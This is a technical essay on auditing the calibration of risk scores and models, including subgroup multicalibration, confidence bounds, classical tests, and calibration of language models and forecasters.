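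Thirty groups can produce about 1.07 billion patterns of membership. Suppose these patterns are equally common and every patient has a score of 0.5. If every patient's risk is also 0.5, the distance with intersections is 0. If a fair coin flip for each pattern has instead fixed the outcome of all patients who share it, the distance is 0.5. An auditor can tell these cases apart only once the sample includes two patients with the same pattern, as in the earlier examples. Derhake and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that k groups can require on the order of 2^(k/2) samples.

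| Groups | Patterns | Minimum to tell 0 from 0.5 | Order of samples to estimate the average lower distance to within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 12,400 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 27,000 | 430 billion |

A large hospital could collect data on 27,000 patients, and about 69,000 would be enough to distinguish these two particular worlds. But the minimum number of patients doubles with every two additional groups, reaching about 900 trillion for 100 groups.

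The number of patients needed depends more on the number of patterns than on the number of groups. Thirty wards with no patients in common produce only 30 patterns, and so do thirty nested groups, such as "older than 40" and "older than 45", if every patient belongs to the largest. Auditing either family takes about as many patients as auditing five freely overlapping groups.

Several independent outcomes for the same case would also help. Derhake and colleagues give the example of several doctors judging whether an X-ray shows a broken bone. If each doctor's answer were a separate coin toss, two doctors would disagree about half the time, but if the X-ray determined the answer, they would never disagree. Ten X-rays with two opinions each would almost always be enough to distinguish these possibilities, however many patterns there are. An auditor of death rates cannot do this, because each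 patient has only one outcome.

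## What can an auditor conclude from a real test set?

Suppose an auditor has a test set of 2,000 patients, sampled at random from the population that a hospital's score will serve, and the score is continuous. Without further assumptions, the auditor cannot put a useful upper limit on its ECE. The cutoff calibration error, which is the largest total residual over any interval of scores divided by the number of patients, is testable on every distribution. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, compute the same quantity on a sample and call it the Kuiper metric. If the score is calibrated, the running total of the residuals is a random walk. Divided by n, its end point has a standard deviation of

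σ = √(Σᵢ vᵢ(1 − vᵢ)) / n,

and the Kuiper metric averages at most about 1.6σ.

### Two statements about 2,000 patients

If v(1 − v) averages 0.14, σ is 0.0084. In large samples the random walk behaves like Brownian motion, whose range exceeds 2.5 standard deviations 5% of the time. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore rejects when the cutoff error on the sample is above 0.021. Suppose the auditor measures 0.015. Two different statements follow:

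- **Failure to reject:** "We found no evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level. A calibrated score would give a cutoff error of 0.015 or more about 29% of the time."
- **Upper confidence bound:** "With 95% confidence, the cutoff calibration error of this score in this population is at most 0.036."

Only the bound limits how wrong the score can be. The true cutoff error exceeds the measured one by at most the largest chance fluctuation over any interval of scores. In large samples, this fluctuation exceeds 2.5√(B/n) at most 5% of the time, where B is the mean squared residual, or Brier score. If B is also 0.14, the margin is 0.021, and adding it to the measured error of 0.015 gives an upper bound of 0.036. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 8,750 patients.

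An auditor who does not want to rely on a large-sample approximation can use the margin

(4√B + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n,

which holds for every n with probability at least 1 − δ. To prove it, we compare the sample with a second, imaginary one, which lets us attach random signs to the residuals at the cost of a factor of 2. The signed residuals form a symmetric random walk, whose expected range is at most twice the square root of the sum of their squares. McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far a function of independent cases strays from its mean, adds the second term. With 2,000 patients and B = 0.14, the margin is 0.088 and the bound on the cutoff error is 0.103. The general bound of Rossellini and colleagues gives a margin of 0.50 at this sample size.

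By the earlier argument about treatment thresholds, a cutoff error of at most 0.036 also means that no increasing function of the score could lower the doctor's loss by more than 0.036 per patient. The smooth calibration error is at most twice the cutoff error, so it is at most 0.072.

A smaller test set makes the calibration test easier to pass but weakens the upper bound on the error. With 200 patients, the rejection threshold rises to 0.066, so a measured error of 0.05 would pass, but the upper bound would be about 0.12. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) gives a real example in its audit of deepfake detectors across subgroups. All its 95% intervals for differences in calibration error include zero, which the paper attributes to having only 70 identities (the people in the recordings), too few to detect gaps of a plausible size. An earlier version reported significant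 gaps, but they came from how its binned ECE handled tied scores.

### What the classical tests miss

Each of the older calibration tests detects a particular pattern of error. Cox's test, which checks the intercept and slope of a fitted logistic curve, detects scores that are too high overall, too extreme or too moderate, but misses residuals that average zero and are uncorrelated with the log-odds of the score. Platt scaling fits the same kind of curve, so it removes the errors that Cox's test can detect. Lee and colleagues argue for tests like T-Cal partly because these tests can detect the errors that remain after Platt scaling.

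David Spiegelhalter's 1986 test compares the Brier score with its expected value if the score were calibrated, which is the average of v(1 − v). The difference is the average of (1 − 2v)(y − v), by the identity used earlier for predicting a score's own loss. The test therefore gives no weight to errors at a score of 1/2, and its weights have opposite signs on either side of 1/2. If the scores are spread symmetrically around 1/2 and are all 0.1 too low, the weighted errors cancel and the test doesn't detect them, although Cox's test would.

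Both tests can miss the same failure. Suppose the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are equally common, and the true death rates are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.85. The gaps of 0.05, −0.1 and 0.05 add up to zero, and they also cancel when weighted by the log-odds or by 1 − 2v. The ECE is 0.067, but the gaps produce no signal on average in either test, whatever the sample size.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test would find this error easily if each score had its own risk class. For each class, the test squares the difference between observed and expected deaths and divides it by the variance, then adds up the results. But like the binned ECE, it misses errors that cancel within a class, and its result depends on the choice of classes. It is also less sensitive to simple errors because it allows for a separate error in every class. Suppose all scores are near 0.17 and are 0.02 too low. With 2,000 patients and a 5% false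 alarm rate, comparing total deaths with expected deaths detects this about two-thirds of the time, while a Hosmer–Lemeshow test with ten classes detects it about 30% of the time.

### Certifying and flagging groups

An auditor who reports on many groups needs to control the chance that any of the reported intervals is wrong. Suppose there are 48 groups, one of which has 100 patients in the test set. If the residuals in that group have a variance of 0.14, an ordinary 95% interval for their average is about ±0.07. To have 95% confidence that all 48 intervals hold together, the auditor can use the union bound, which widens this group's margin to ±0.12.

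The union bound ignores the overlap between groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for it by resampling. They consider the gap between a group's average on some metric and a target. For calibration, the metric is the residual y − f(x), the target is 0, and each combination of group and predicted value counts as a separate group. The auditor then certifies groups in four steps:

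1. Draw n patients with replacement from the test set.
2. For every group, compute how far its average moved from the original one, and scale the difference to account for the group's size.
3. Record the largest scaled difference over all groups.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values to set every group's margin.

All the bounds hold simultaneously because a single percentile covers the largest difference. A group passes at tolerance γ if its intervals lie between −γ and γ at every predicted value.

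The scaling matters because without it, the noisy averages in tiny groups would dominate the maximum. A first version multiplies each difference by the square of the group's share, which keeps the maximum stable but makes the margins for small groups far too wide. For a group with 1% of the patients, the margin is about 1,000 times wider than the number of members would normally imply. The recommended version removes this factor for groups above a chosen minimum share, such as 1%.

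The guarantee covers infinite families of finite VC dimension, but only in the limit of large samples. In one simulation with a nominal level of 90%, all the rescaled bounds held in 81% of trials with 200 cases and 88% of trials with 1,600. An auditor with small groups should therefore treat "95% confidence" as approximate.

An auditor who only flags bad groups can accept a weaker guarantee, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a false certificate. Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. Given m groups and a target rate α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. With 48 groups and α = 10%, a single flag requires a p-value below 0.002, but twenty flags only require p-values below 0.042.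 Their theorem covers disjoint groups, and overlapping groups with a yes-or-no metric and a known target. It does not directly cover calibration errors of either sign in overlapping groups, although they expect the procedure to work more widely.

In their main experiment, they audited COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, on 6,781 people grouped by combinations of race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among African-American defendants the high false positive rates were concentrated in the younger groups.

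They also examined the reoffending rate among people labelled high-risk, which is closer to calibration because it is an outcome rate at one value of the score. Among 2,525 Black and white high-risk defendants, the rate was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants, with 90% confidence. The flagging procedure found three groups whose rate was more than 5 points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. These results compare groups with each other, so they cannot show whether any group's rate matches a stated probability.

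### Audits of deployed models

Guy and colleagues summarize calibration across groups in one number by dividing each group's Kuiper metric by its standard deviation under calibration and taking the maximum. In one example, they predicted which households in Orange County, California, own a tablet computer, using a quarter of 10,680 households as the test set. After recalibration, the overall error was 0.0138, slightly below the 0.0144 expected from a calibrated predictor. But among up to 1,000 automatically generated groups, the worst group's metric was 4.5 standard deviations from zero.

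Because this value is the maximum over the groups, the auditor must correct for the number of groups. Under the Brownian approximation, the union bound gives a calibrated predictor at most a 5% chance of exceeding 4.37 on at least one of 1,001 groups. A value of 4.5 is therefore only just significant, and the approximation is poor for the smallest groups, which may have as few as ten members. For all of California, with 134,094 households, the worst group was about 6.1 standard deviations from zero, which is much stronger evidence of miscalibration. The overall error was again below the level expected by chance.

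When errors were not divided by the standard deviation, the largest error in the data for all of California rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after recalibration. Chance alone would produce an average error of 0.19 in the group with the 0.53 error, so this version mostly measures noise in tiny groups.

*MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta tested on 147 production models. On one platform, it did better than Platt scaling in live experiments for 24 of 27 models. On the other, it reduced the ECE for 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. For the worst tenth of models, the ECE rose by at least 7.6%. In a second period with 65 models, it rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. These ECE figures have no confidence intervals and do not measure calibration within groups, so they are evidence of better overall calibration rather than of multicalibration. Many engineers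 also struggled to say which groups they should protect.

An auditor can let the data suggest the groups, but then needs fresh patients to test them. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one sample to form "pockets" of patients who are similar in the features that predict the outcome, and another to estimate the average error in each pocket. The intervals for these errors hold jointly and allow for correlation between patients from the same hospital. If a pocket's interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03, the auditor reports having ruled out an average error of 0.03 or more in either direction for that pocket.

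The audit labels a pocket "untested" if it has fewer than 100 patients, or if the predictions imply fewer than ten deaths or ten survivors. A pocket with a predicted mortality of 2% therefore needs at least 500 patients. The label keeps readers from mistaking a lack of data for a pass.

Modenesi and colleagues applied the audit to APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to benchmark mortality. In a low-risk pocket containing half of the audited stays, predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate. In synthetic data based on a care-management algorithm, they detected no overall error, but the score predicted too little illness in the sickest pockets and too much elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented where the score was too low for everyone, and they also found a gap between Black and white patients within pockets. Fixing the first problem requires correcting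 the score for the sickest patients of both races, whereas the second is a difference between similar patients. The method estimates only the average error in each pocket, so opposite errors at different scores can still cancel.

Language models show similar cancellation. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) studied twelve models on four benchmarks and found that many were overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. Their method learns a representation that places inputs with similar residuals close together, then averages the residuals of neighbours. A penalty keeps the neighbourhoods from becoming so small that they fit individual outcomes. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, overall calibration looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates of local error had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

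For some models the overall error is large. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) measured the ECE of Llama-3.1-405B on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as 0.118 (95% interval 0.113 to 0.124). For Qwen3-Next-80B it was 0.143 (0.137 to 0.149). The confidences were the probabilities that the models assigned to their answer tokens. A model may express quite different confidence in words when someone asks how sure it is, so that stated confidence needs a separate audit. If that audit used 2,000 questions and the Brier score were 0.09, the large-sample margin on the cutoff error would be about 0.017.

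### Accurate models and rare errors

Wang argues that calibration becomes harder to verify as models improve. Suppose a model has an error rate of ε, and the gap between accuracy and confidence changes at a rate of at most L as the confidence changes. If we estimate the ECE from n questions with B bins, variation within the bins can hide an error of about L/B, and chance adds about √(εB/n), because an outcome that goes wrong with probability ε has a variance of about ε. The two are equal when B is (L²n/ε)^(1/3), which gives an error of

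(Lε/n)^(1/3).

For L = 1, ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this gives 27 bins and an error of about 0.037. Wang also gives a lower bound with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors, using a method that Lepski and colleagues developed in 1999 for a related problem.

The table sets L and all constants to 1.

| Error rate ε | Estimation error with 1,000 questions | As a share of ε | Questions needed to reach ε/2 |
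|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.3 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.7 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 2.2 | 80,000 |

The estimation error falls as the model improves, but more slowly than the model's error rate. With 1,000 questions, an auditor could not tell from such an estimate whether a model with a 1% error rate had a calibration error of 2%.

An auditor can sometimes detect gaps smaller than 0.037, because the formula describes the worst case for estimating the ECE, in which the gap may change sign from one bin to the next. If a model states 95% confidence for every question but is right only 93% of the time, it makes about 70 errors in 1,000 questions instead of 50. The standard deviation of the error count is about 7, so the auditor would usually notice this gap of 0.02. Even gaps that change sign are easier to detect than to estimate. Repeating the T-Cal calculation with a variance of ε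 gives a detectable gap of about (ε√L/n)^(2/5), or 0.019 in the example.

The assumptions are also in tension. The variance is about ε only if most confidences are near 1 − ε, but then they cover a narrow range, and a gap that changes gradually can't vary much across it. If all confidences lie between 0.9 and 1, variation within B bins hides only about 0.1L/B, and the formula gives 0.017 instead of 0.037. The auditor must also know L, and Wang's estimate of 1.41 for Llama-3.1-405B has a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.02.

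In some conclusions about leaderboards, Wang applies the formula to the wrong quantity. Wang calls the rankings of three models noise in 37 of 57 MMLU subjects because the differences in accuracy are smaller than the limit for calibration. But accuracy is a plain average, which is much easier to estimate than calibration error. In high-school psychology, for example, the differences are below the calibration limit, yet the ranking changed in only 2% of resampled data sets.

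### Saving labels

When outcomes are expensive to obtain, an auditor could choose which cases to label. Wang claims that choosing the confidence levels adaptively reduces the estimation error to about √(ε/n), or 0.007 in the example. The auditor would first find where the model is overconfident or underconfident, then use those signs to average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. However, the proof assumes that a gap that changes gradually can stay close to zero only over a short range of confidence levels. Such a gap could instead stay close to zero everywhere, leaving the auditor unable to determine its sign at any confidence level. In Wang's experiments, 2,000 labels gave estimation errors below 0.01 on MMLU for three models, but all three had large calibration errors, which make the signs easy to find.

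An auditor can also stop as soon as the evidence against the score is strong enough. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on each patient's outcome y at the odds implied by the score v. Each bet multiplies the money by 1 + λ(y − v), and the auditor chooses λ before seeing the outcome. If the score is calibrated on every group in a family, bets that depend only on the score and on membership of one of the groups have no expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, so the auditor can check after every patient and reject the score if the money reaches 20 units. If the score is 0.5 and the true death rate is 0.6, an auditor who bets as if the rate were 0.6 needs about 150 patients on average to reject the score.

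*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops a test with this freedom to stop early. Its null hypothesis is that a model meets a required performance level on every subgroup above a minimum size. The test concerns performance rather than calibration, but the paper describes multicalibration as the closest analogue.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) reduces the number of model queries an auditor needs, rather than the number of outcome labels. The auditor selects records from a pool, asks the model's owner for the outputs and learns to compare them across disjoint groups without reconstructing the model. One version works even if the owner falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, as long as the probability of falsification is below one half. The method estimates the largest difference in average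 output between groups. A hospital could use it to find out whether men receive higher risk scores than women, but not whether either group's scores match its death rate, because that requires outcomes.

Without outcomes, an auditor cannot estimate the calibration of a single score, since the same scores are compatible with many death rates. Answers to several related questions can still reveal miscalibration if they contradict each other. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives the example of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for questions about a text. When users asked separately about three mutually exclusive labels, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The true frequencies of such labels add up to at most 1, so the answers are too high by at least 0.14 in total, an average calibration error of at least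 0.047 per question.

An auditor should not treat every contradiction as a calibration error. Suppose the answers to "A?" and "not A?" are (0, ½), (1, ½), (0, ¾) and (1, ¼), each for a quarter of the inputs. The average distance to the nearest consistent pair of answers is 3/16 per question. If A occurs exactly when the first answer is 1, the first question is perfectly calibrated. On the second question, the answer ½ is also calibrated, while ¾ and ¼ are each off by ¼. The second question's ECE is therefore 1/8, and the average over the two questions is 1/16. Kato proves that this is the smallest error compatible with the answers, so reporting 3/16 would overstate the provable error by a factor of three.

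Like the ECE, the largest provable lower bound can jump when the answers change slightly. Kato therefore uses weights that change gradually with the answer, as in the smooth calibration error. In a preregistered study, this method gave positive lower bounds for all seven combinations of model and text data set that reached the final stage. The bounds ranged from 0.029 to 0.194, using samples of 2,000 to 10,000 unlabelled items. They were between about half and nine tenths of the binned errors computed with labels. Each bound applies to the weighted average over all questions, not to any particular question. A lower bound of zero does not show that a model is calibrated, because its answers can be perfectly consistent and have nothing to do with the truth.

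### Passing without knowledge

Passing a calibration test does not show that a score is informative, even if the test is well designed and has plenty of labels. As in the first section, a score that gives every patient the population's death rate passes. Producing that score requires knowing the death rate, but a forecaster who can adjust forecasts in response to earlier outcomes can pass without knowing it.

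A forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day without randomizing can fail badly. If it rains when, and only when, the forecast is below 1/2, every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that randomizing solves this problem, provided that the weather does not depend on that day's random choice. Their method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, and the online learning algorithm described earlier builds on it. With K = 100 possible forecasts and a million days, that algorithm's error bound is about 0.02, up to constants, for any sequence of weather. Also requiring calibration on 1,000 groups would barely change the bound.

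Better tests of a single forecaster do not solve the problem, because an ignorant forecaster can pass any test over a fixed number of days that reliably accepts the true probabilities. Alvaro Sandroni proved this in 2003. We can treat the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Suppose the test accepts the true probabilities with probability at least 95%. A forecaster who knew the probabilities nature used to choose the weather could then pass with at least that probability by announcing them. By the minimax theorem, a single randomized strategy therefore passes with probability at least 95% whatever nature does.

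This argument does not apply to a score that the hospital fixes before the test, because that score cannot pass by reacting to the test outcomes. For example, if the death rate could be either 0.1 or 0.4, no constant score chosen in advance is calibrated in both cases. An auditor can also compare two forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a likelihood comparison identifies that forecaster unless the other's forecasts become nearly the same.

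A calibration test can also give an informed forecaster a reason to withhold information. Suppose 500 patients have a risk of 0.3 and another 500 have a risk of 0.5. If a forecaster reports these risks, chance alone produces an average sample ECE of about 0.017. Reporting 0.4 for everyone lowers that average to about 0.012, because a single large group has less noise.

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected error. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* constructs one from two bins. For a given boundary between the bins, we add up the residuals in each bin, square the two totals and add the squares. When the reports are the true probabilities, the expected result is the sum of the outcomes' variances, 230 in this example, wherever the boundary lies. Other reports add the squared bias in each bin, so they cannot score lower. A score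 of 0.4 for everyone also gives 230, so the measure removes the incentive to hide information but does not reward providing it. The Brier score does reward it, averaging 0.23 for the true risks and 0.24, which is worse, for the constant.
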